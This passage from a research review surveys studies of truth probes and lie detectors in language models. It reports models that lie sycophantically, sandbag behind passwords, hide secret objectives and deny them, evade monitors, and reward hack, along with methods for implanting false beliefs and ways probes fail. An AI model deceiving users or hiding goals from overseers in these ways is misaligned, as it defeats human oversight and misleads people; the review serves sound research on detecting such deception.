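| Statement | Stored numbers | Score with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 1) | 3 |
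| False, affirmative | (−1, −1) | −3 |
| True, negated | (1, −1) | −1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 1) | 1 |

The two numbers are identical for all affirmative statements, so training a probe only on those does not favor the first number over the second. A probe with weights of 1 and 2 ranks affirmative statements perfectly but negated ones backwards. Training on both kinds of statement moves the weight onto the first number.

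How well a truth probe generalizes also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, they ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0, but in the middle layers they transferred well to negated statements.

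### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides were partly right. They propose that a model has some directions that work for every kind of truth, some for several kinds and some for only one.

The researchers built datasets for five kinds of truth. Definitional truths include "A triangle has three sides", and empirical ones include the boiling point of water. Logical truths follow from rules of inference. Fictional truths hold within a story, for example, that Frodo carried the ring to Mordor. The ethical examples concern whether an action is wrong. The first four sets contain about 1,200 statements each, half of them false, and the ethical set contains 4,000.

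They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked a model science questions to get its own answers. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer, which Llama-3.3-70B did 8.5% of the time. In the honest comparison cases, the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell the lies from the honest answers by detecting agreement.

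In the other set, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as a lie.

In Llama-3.3-70B, every probe scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, and on some earlier tests of deception, such as one in which a model hides insider trading. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, well below chance. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains together, it did well on every one. They conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on one domain don't find it.

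The expectation-inverted result depends partly on how the statements are labelled. True statements count as lies in this set, so a probe that detected literal truth would score close to 0, while one that detected whether a statement was what the user had asked for would score close to 1. The ordinary truth probes scored 0.55, so they did neither consistently.

The combined probe is also more complicated than a single signal that means "true" everywhere. It has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary prompts and below them when the model is pretending to be dishonest. A weighted sum of "this is true" and "this is the pretending prompt" can't do that, because the prompt would add the same amount to every statement's score and leave their order unchanged. The probe must therefore use something that depends on both, such as whether the statement is what the prompt called for, or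 combine several narrower signals.

### Comparing two directions

Two probes can have very different weights and still give similar scores. The usual measure of similarity between directions, the cosine, treats every direction in activation space alike. But activations hardly vary along most directions, so a probe's weights there barely affect its scores. Ying and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes this into account:

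cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. For example, if two uncorrelated activations have variances of 9 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), the ordinary cosine is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which suggests the probes have nothing in common. The Mahalanobis version is (9 − 1)/(√10 × √10) = 0.8, because both probes give the same weight to the activation that varies most.

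Across all pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, as measured by AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For example, the ordinary cosine was close to zero both for definitional and empirical truth, where transfer was excellent (0.99), and for sycophancy and definitional truth, where it was poor (0.60).

The close fit is partly to be expected, because the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates that data almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores closely follow it must do well too. Still, the result undermines some researchers' earlier argument that models have separate notions of truth because the cosines between their truth directions are low. Those low cosines now provide little evidence either way.

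Ying and colleagues have better evidence that narrow directions exist. They trained a probe on all domains and removed its direction from the activations, repeating this until they had removed most of what the domains shared. Probes trained on a single domain still classified that domain well, but most did no better than chance on the others. Another analysis, which removed one kind of truth at a time, suggested that the largest share of the truth information lies in directions shared by three to six domains. The model therefore seems to represent truth through many directions of varying breadth rather than through a single signal with a few exceptions.

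### Directions that detect but don't steer

A probe can find a direction that the model never uses. To test whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its truth directions, Ying and colleagues steered the model by adding a truth direction to its activations. On 1,024 factual questions, they compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, directions specific to one domain raised the difference by 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes mean that the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one rose by about 5% or fell by about 7%.

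Their explanation is that a general direction may be a sum of narrower ones. If a model used one direction for facts and another for pleasing users, a probe that added the two could detect both kinds of lie. But pushing the activations along the sum would change both at once, and changing one could undo the benefit of changing the other. The results fit this account, since the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The test also favoured the narrow directions, because it used only factual questions and most of those directions came from factual data.

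The effects are small, but they matter for the argument about shared weights. A general direction that only a probe uses could help people catch lies, but training couldn't spread honesty through it from one kind of report to another, because the model's answers wouldn't depend on it.

### What post-training moved

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they came from, which had only been pretrained. They trained probes on factual, logical, definitional and fictional truths, and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base model to 0.62 in the chat model for Llama-70B, and from 0.74 to 0.59 for Llama-8B. Since 0.5 is chance, post-training removed at least half of the probes' advantage over guessing.

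A probe trained on sycophantic lies still detected them almost perfectly in the 70-billion-parameter chat model. The model's activations therefore still distinguish these lies from honest answers, but along directions less similar to those for ordinary truth. The model used one set of weights for all its reports both before and after post-training, so sharing weights did not keep the two signals similar. Even with an excellent detector for factual falsehoods, a developer would need examples of sycophantic lies to detect them reliably.

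A score of 0.74 is already weak for a detector, so the separation didn't begin with post-training. The drop is also less robust in other models. In two Qwen models, it appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalized large probe weights more strongly, a setting they also used for the Llama comparison.

They suggest that the shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they didn't test whether one causes the other. Post-training could make a model more sycophantic by rewarding agreement, and the change in its activations could be a side effect. Some of these answers may also not be lies. If the user's opinion misdirects the model's search for an answer, as Chen and colleagues found, a truth probe that finds no mismatch would be correct.

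### Pandey's higher scores

Pandey, whose work on shared attention heads suggests a common mechanism, reports much better transfer between sycophancy and truth. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts and tested on true and false statements scored 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 in Mistral-7B and 0.85 in Qwen3-8B. Only the probe for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, had a score (0.61) similar to those of Ying and colleagues.

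Pandey attributes the difference to how researchers find the directions. On this account, a probe fitted to all of a layer's activations captures features specific to its training task as well as the signal that the tasks share. Two such probes can be almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. A difference of means captures only the shared part, so it should transfer better.

This explanation doesn't fit Pandey's method. The probes that scored between 0.83 and 0.85 used logistic regression on all the activations at one layer, as Ying and colleagues' probes did. The low cosine isn't good evidence either, because the ordinary cosine can be close to zero for probes that transfer almost perfectly.

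A more likely reason is that the two studies measured different things.

| | Ying and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy examples | The model keeps its own answer or drops it for the user's | The user's answer is right or wrong |
| Where the probe reads | The model's reply | The end of the prompt, before the reply |
| Transfer tested | In both directions | From sycophancy to true-or-false statements |
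| Largest model tested | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |

Pandey's labels describe the user's claim, regardless of how the model responds. Gemma-2-2B usually corrected mistaken users and Qwen3-8B never did, yet their probes transferred about equally well. This suggests that the probes detect whether a claim is false, as the true-or-false task also requires, rather than whether the model is about to lie.

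Both results could therefore be correct. A model may have a common signal for people's false claims, while its own sycophantic replies differ from its honest ones along other directions. A monitor might still catch some sycophantic lies by reading the signal at the end of the prompt and then checking whether the reply agrees with the user. Pandey doesn't propose using the probes this way, and estimates that a working monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9 with few false alarms.

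Pandey also measured transfer before and after the training that made Mistral-7B less sycophantic, and it barely changed (0.844 before and 0.836 after). With similar training, Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.674 to 0.648. These results may not contradict the finding that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of truth, because Pandey trained one narrow behaviour with a small LoRA adapter, whereas a company's post-training changes much more. The Gemma figures come from layer 14 and the earlier score of 0.83 comes from layer 22, so the choice of layer made more difference than the training did.

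### Probes that track what the model should say

Some probes fail on new lies because they learned to detect something other than truth. In most training data, the true answer is also the more likely one and the one the model is instructed to give, so a probe can do well by detecting either of those properties.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with role-play. They had three models answer questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal party member from *1984*. A lie, by their definition, is any statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. On Llama-3.3-70B, most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

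However, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the type of prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both true and false answers after the same character prompt. Some probes still worked, but the score of the probe from *Did you lie?* fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

Another test paired correct answers that broke an instruction with wrong answers that followed it. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give its answer in square brackets, and the two replies were "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on questions like this, and the exception ranked answers backwards in two of the other tests. To a large extent, these probes had learned to detect whether the model was following instructions.

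von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe of their own on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. They included questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that obeying and telling the truth came apart. This probe scored 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. That is good evidence for a fairly general truth signal, because the probe had seen only three topics and none of the characters. But the test covered role-play and instructions, so it doesn't show that the same probe would detect sycophancy.

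Von Klinski and colleagues also label instructed falsehoods the opposite way from Ying and colleagues. When a prompt asks for a false statement and the model makes a true one, they count the statement as true, while Ying and colleagues count it as a lie. A probe that scored perfectly on one test would therefore fail the other. Researchers need to agree on what the signal should track in such cases before asking whether a model has one signal for honesty.

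*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading a probe can be when it is trained only on honest examples. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. This is the same calculation as in the bridge network. With an ally, the truth and the required report are always the same, so a probe trained on those cases could be detecting either one. With a rival, they are always opposite, so any probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required report add up to 1.

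Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained only on ally cases scored 0.006 for truth at the final layer when tested on rival cases, so it detected the required lie almost perfectly. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations, so training had not erased the truth from the model, though the 0.006 alone could suggest it had.

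The bit appears in the prompt, so this probe may have been reading a stored copy of it rather than a belief the model was using. In a harder version, the model had to compare two quantities to work out the bit. A probe trained on both kinds of case again reached 1.000, but only in the later layers, and none of the models lied reliably in this version. As in Ying and colleagues' experiments, the better detector steered the model poorly. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma model along the direction that scored 1.000 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

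The remedy in both studies is to include examples where the truth and the expected answer differ. A developer who has never caught a model lying for its own reasons may have no examples of that kind of lie to include. The choice of examples also matters. According to Jayabahu, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared about 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their scores to the pair of prompts that produced the training data.

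The research group EleutherAI saw similar failures in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. After the contest, it tested five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Each probe worked very well on some datasets, but on at least one it ranked lies as more honest than truthful answers. The group's best detector without access to activations used a second model to check the suspect model's claims against the second model's own knowledge, and scored 0.926. Adding information from inside the suspect model raised the score only to 0.945. However, most of the lies in the contest were about checkable facts, and an outside judge would have much less evidence for detecting a model's lies about its own goals or reasoning.

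Simplifying the activations before fitting a probe may help it generalize. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) recorded activations while models played harmless and harmful characters, and kept only the main directions along which the activations varied. Probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better between datasets when they used these few directions instead of the raw activations.

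### New kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues' combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in its test. Hopkins and colleagues, working with Anthropic, set a harder test by training models on half the kinds of lie and testing them on the other half. They collected lies in 12 settings, including sycophancy, false statements under pressure, misleading explanations and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly or denying an ability). They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer the question "Did you lie?"

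Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie the detectors had seen. On new kinds it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had no such training. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Transfer seemed to depend on surface resemblance. Detectors trained on models that falsely denied being able to work with ASCII art (pictures made of text characters) also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies did not help detectors catch lies told in role-play.

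These detectors answer in words, so their failure doesn't show that the activations lack a general signal. Some of the labels were also doubtful, since about a quarter changed when Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check them against the full record. In role-play, a prompt may change what the model represents as true, and the detector would then be learning to recognise a change of context rather than a lie.

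Still, the result counts against a simple version of the argument from shared weights. Each detector was a copy of a Gemma model with a small LoRA adapter, so it shared nearly all its weights with the model whose lies it judged. If those weights had held one easily reached signal for "I said something false", training on about 5,000 examples should have taught the detector to report it for any kind of lie. Instead, the detector seems to have learned what particular kinds of lie look like.

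Larger models did much better without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. This doesn't show that the model used an internal truth signal, because a capable model can often recognise a lie from the transcript and its factual knowledge. Models also did better when prompted to judge whether another AI had lied than when prompted about their own answers.

*Did you lie?* found that lies a model learns in training are even harder to detect, although it is often unclear whether such models still believe what they deny. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model against a truth signal can also make that signal less informative.

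## Does training a model to say false things change what it believes?

Lie detectors do badly on models trained to say false things, and one possible reason is that some of those models aren't lying. If a model uses the same weights to represent the world and to talk about it, training it to say something false may also change what it represents as true, in which case it would be mistaken.

Suppose a model learned in pretraining that a bridge had closed permanently. Developers then fine-tune the model to tell anyone who asks that the bridge is open. The model may come to believe this, learn to say it by reflex, or keep its old belief and lie. Asking it other questions about the bridge can help distinguish these outcomes.

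| Outcome | "Is the bridge open?" | "How do I get across the river?" | "When did it reopen?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Yes | Over the bridge | "It never closed" |
| Reflex | Yes | By another crossing | "It closed for good in 2019" |
| Lie | Yes | By another crossing, unless that would give the lie away | An invented date |

If training changed what the model believes, that would partly support the argument that shared weights limit lying, because training would have altered the world model instead of building machinery to contradict it. People would still get false information, and a lie detector would find nothing because the model's report would match its world model. But the false belief would also cause errors in the model's routes, so ordinary accuracy tests could reveal it.

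If the false answer is a reflex, it bypasses whatever the model has learned about the bridge, which would count against the premise that reports draw on the world model. A lie detector might find nothing in that case either, though an unusual question could bring out the truth. If the answer is a lie, sharing weights hasn't prevented lying, but the truth is probably still in the activations for a detector to find.

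### Measuring belief

One way to measure belief is to compare what a model says with and without a reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* does this with 1,500 scenarios, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model answers one prompt that gives it an incentive to misstate the fact and three neutral prompts about the same fact. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two indirect questions that test its consistency. If the neutral answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief and counts a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie. Otherwise, the benchmark treats the model as having no belief about the fact. Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of scenarios, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63%.

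A benchmark that treats a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs works only if those answers are honest. A model trained to say in every conversation that a closed bridge is open would say so under neutral questioning too, and the benchmark would record that as its belief. For such models, researchers need other evidence. They can set tasks that depend on the fact without asking about it, read the reasoning that the model writes before answering, or apply a truth probe. Each method can mislead. For example, written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation behind an answer, and a probe may detect something other than truth.

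Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that imperfect tools are only part of why it is hard to tell what a model believes. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. This works with animals because we have a good idea of what they want. If a hungry dog runs to a cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. With language models, researchers are often unsure about both the beliefs and the goals, so many combinations could explain the same behaviour. A chatbot's behaviour also consists mostly of statements, and when two of them conflict, it isn't obvious which one expresses the belief.

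A model's beliefs may also change with the prompt. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and surging adrenaline, as if writing a story. This response would count as a lie on the benchmark. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. They think this prompt really changed what Gemini believed about itself, partly because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

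A learned reflex can also be mistaken for an attempt to deceive. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Researchers can test a model similarly by changing what its listener seems to know and checking whether its false statements adapt. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is trying to make Alice believe anything.

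Their main concern is strategic deception, which involves goals as well as beliefs. The argument about shared weights depends only on whether the truth still guides the model in other tasks. Their suggestion of studying models that take actions seems right for testing this, because a planned route that avoids the bridge is better evidence of what the model believes than another statement about the bridge.

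### Models that researchers trained to lie

Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have trained to deceive. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven open-weight families of these models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of these groups trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and acknowledged that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". For three other families, the evidence couldn't rule out that the models were acting by reflex. For example, a model that gives hints about a secret word without saying it may have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

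The best evidence came from models trained to treat the user as a man or a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. Even in these models, the belief was unstable. One model had been trained to treat the user as female, but it assumed the user was male 23% of the time when Cooney and colleagues gave it new tasks in which gender mattered.

The institute then trained 13 models, using Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models had seven hidden behaviours between them, such as inventing academic citations or underperforming on maths questions in English. To create each model, Cooney and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the original model how to behave and what to deny. They collected its reasoning and answers, had another model make small edits, and discarded examples whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They then trained on the remaining examples with the prompt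 removed.

The resulting models mention their secret explicitly in their reasoning but deny knowing it when asked. For example, when a user asks one of them to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine "allée". If the user asks directly about her gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing and replies that it has no information about it.

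Training had rewarded this reasoning, so it couldn't establish on its own that the models held a belief. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested some of the models on new kinds of task. The gender models acted on the intended gender in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. Even a perfectly consistent model might score below 100%, because gender was relevant to the tasks but not always needed to complete them. The models trained to do badly at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

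Cooney and colleagues tried three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The first is a standard deception probe. The second is a probe on the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?" The third ignores activations and uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector detects and the share of honest answers it correctly labels honest.

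| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probes' signal weakened but didn't disappear. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so some of the fall in balanced accuracy probably comes from the cut-off score, which the researchers had set using ordinary chatbot replies.

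Fine-tuning doesn't explain all of the detectors' failures. When Cooney and colleagues prompted the original Qwen models to show the gender behaviour, without fine-tuning them, the standard probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly, so these two methods seem unsuited to this kind of secret. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened its signal. Training may have made the denials more automatic, though the study didn't test this.

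A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. They point out that this problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build verified test cases only from lies that are detectable in some way.

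### Knowledge that survives censorship

Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, so researchers can study false answers that they didn't train into a model themselves. Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally answer correctly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked how much more these models know than they usually reveal. They wrote 90 questions on 12 topics and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include.

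A fact counted as revealed if, across ten sampled answers to each question, the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the censored facts before fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, and 73% afterward. The examples contained none of the censored facts, so the model must already have known them.

Simpler methods also worked. One placed 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt. Another replaced the usual chat format with a document that quoted a "Chinese AI" and then introduced a reply from an "Unbiased AI", which the model then wrote. Both methods made DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had all started with honesty scores below 30 out of 100, much more honest. No method removed every false answer.

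Some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations helped, and so did fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers. This suggests the censorship depends heavily on the context in which the model learned it, as a reflex or a narrow lie would.

A model that retains knowledge of the facts may not believe them. Pretraining text probably includes both official Chinese accounts and foreign ones, and a model that writes as an "Unbiased AI" may only be predicting what such a speaker would say. The detection results are better evidence that the models represent their false answers as false. When Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model to judge its own answers as if another model had written them, it did almost as well as an uncensored judge.

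Asking the models to confess was less reliable. Qwen3-32B confessed fairly accurately, though with more false alarms, while the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Probes trained on general facts nearly matched self-judgement in the smaller model but did worse in the larger one.

The results can't show how much knowledge censorship training erases. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused. The models may never have learned the facts that nobody extracted, or the training may have removed them.

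### Implanting a false belief

Other researchers try to change a model's beliefs on purpose. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true. The target model then trains on them as it would on ordinary text. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues used 40,000 such documents, mixed with an equal number of web pages, to teach Llama-3.3-70B one false claim at a time. One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F.

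Slocum and colleagues tested how widely the models applied the false claims by asking for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Across 24 claims, the models generally applied what the training documents had taught them, except when the claim was absurd. The researchers also warned the models that their training had included something false, asked them to criticise text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Most of the beliefs persisted. When the claim came from a prompt rather than training, the models used it in their work but often abandoned it when challenged.

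Models trained on absurd claims treated them as true in some tasks but not in others. For example, a model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test on Llama-3.1-8B by training probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. The model may still believe a claim that these probes detect, because they seem to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked, and the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web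 pages do.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned models on documents that stated a claim and flagged it as false, and the models still came to believe it. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, one claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres gold. Asked about a race between Sheeran and a user who runs the distance in 12 seconds, the models predicted that Sheeran would win by a massive margin. With specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same effect with documents labelled as fiction.

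Mayne and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards representing claims as true. A model can learn a solution that includes the warning, but the solution is unstable under further training. This is some of the best evidence that shared weights tend to keep what a model believes in line with what it says, because it suggests that repeating a claim while representing it as false is harder to sustain than believing it. But these models learned from documents, and training on answers to users may work differently.

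A model can also learn to adopt beliefs from its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time. That rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

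They looked for disbelief with a refinement of the logit lens, measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers. These words appeared when the original model processed text asserting a false fact from the tag, but much less in the trained model. The trained model therefore seems to change the fact it is working with, not only its final answer. Its beliefs still held up less well when challenged than beliefs learned from documents about a single fact.

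Sutradhar and Roger report that training models on documents about one false fact also made them worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, while the model that took its facts from the prompt kept most of this ability. If developers notice this damage and train the model to correct it, the training could also weaken the false belief somewhat.

Training a model on documents doesn't always change what it treats as acceptable in its own behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. This training didn't prevent the wider misalignment that can follow when a model learns to reward hack.

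### When belief and report stay apart

Whether a model believes a falsehood can depend on how developers teach it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.6-27B false versions of 12 facts, using two sets of training answers. They produced one set with a prompt that told a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. They produced the other with a prompt that described a world in which the fact was true, including its consequences. They removed both prompts before training, so the trained model saw only questions and answers.

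All the trained models stated the false facts. To find out whether the truth had survived inside them, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a truth probe and calculated

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. If true statements average 3, false ones average 1 and s is 0.5, the surviving belief is 4. A negative result means that the probe rates the falsehood as truer than the fact. Answers from the coherent world left most models below zero. The bare instruction to assert the falsehood tended to leave the old belief stronger, and the models that kept more of it also misbehaved more on unrelated questions.

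In another experiment, they trained the same model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. It then gave wrong answers to new open-ended questions, but still assigned more probability to the right answers in multiple-choice questions. The model may have been lying in its open-ended answers, or it may have learned a reflex of answering wrongly in the one format used in training.

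Training on rewards can also change what a model claims without changing what it knows to the same degree. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B as a shopping assistant before and after training that rewarded user satisfaction. When the prompt showed that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the share of answers claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the prompt left this information out, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's multiple-choice probabilities suggested that it hadn't become much more confused about the facts.

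Liang and colleagues measure indifference to truth as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. An honest model has an r close to 1, and a model that systematically asserts the opposite of what it believes has an r close to −1. Both score near 0 because their claims depend on their beliefs. A model that praises every product for having some feature, whether or not it believes the product has it, scores near 1. The probabilities it gives may still be accurate, but they don't affect what it asserts.

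Training the model to make these false claims couldn't easily have made it believe them, because the facts changed from one prompt to the next. Training can overwrite what a model has learned about a fixed fact, such as a baking temperature, but here it would have had to damage the model's ability to read the prompt.

Training a model to say something false seems most likely to change what it believes when the falsehood is plausible and training surrounds it with a consistent story. The model can say the falsehood without believing it when the claim contradicts much of what it knows, or when training changes only how it answers in a particular setting. The same should be true when the model needs the truth for other tasks. The institute's gender models are a mild example, since Cooney and colleagues trained them both to act on the user's gender and to deny knowing it.

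The system that guards the diamond is stronger. Its developers train it to predict the camera footage accurately, so training would correct any false belief that spread from its reports to its predictions. Its world model would stay accurate while its reports contradicted it, so sharing weights wouldn't make it believe its false reports.

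## Does training one output to be honest or dishonest change the others?

Developers can't check everything a model says, so they would like to train it to be honest on questions they can check and have that honesty carry over to the rest. Shared weights might help, because an update that changes one answer also changes the weights used to produce every other answer. Dishonesty could carry over in the same way. Both effects are called spillover, which happens when training that rewards only one output also changes another.

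### Training models to own up

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published a comparison of honesty techniques by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied how users' opinions override knowledge). In one experiment, they trained models to report honestly on their own deceptive answers, then measured honesty in five settings unlike the training data. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%. In three of the settings, earlier training had taught the model to lie about a particular fact unrelated to the honesty examples.

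According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, fine-tuning on generic examples of honesty raised the rate from 27% to 65%. That is higher than the figure for training on self-reports, so general honesty training seems to have worked better.

Part of each gain may have little to do with honesty, since even ordinary fine-tuning made Casademunt and colleagues' censored models more truthful. It is also often unclear whether models trained to lie believe their statements are false, as *Did you lie?* showed.

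In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan tested a bigger difference between training and use. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each. The assistant answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, including the wrong answers and the admissions.

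Li and colleagues then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective. In one, the model booked travel for visitors to a conference, and its system prompt told it to use only American Airlines, even though the flights were far more expensive, and to keep this secret. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with F1, which is high only if the model admits most of its real objectives and rarely admits to one it doesn't have. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. When questioned further, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none.

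Training the model to be honest in one kind of report also made it more honest in another, but did not change how it acted. It completed its hidden objectives about as often as before, and evaded a monitor about as well.

The model may also have confessed because it had become less obedient, since confessing meant breaking the system prompt's instruction to keep the secret. When Li and colleagues gave the model system instructions that conflicted with a user's, it followed the system's 61% of the time, down from 72% before fine-tuning. They traced the drop to the training on wrong answers and think it probably contributed to the confessions, but doubt it was the main cause. An 11-point drop seems too small to explain the change from constant denial to almost constant admission.

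### When there is a lie to correct

Li and colleagues also trained a model on the admissions alone. The wrong answers still appeared in the conversations, but the model no longer learned to produce them. Most of the effect disappeared. The model detected far fewer hidden objectives on two of the tasks and revealed no details on any task.

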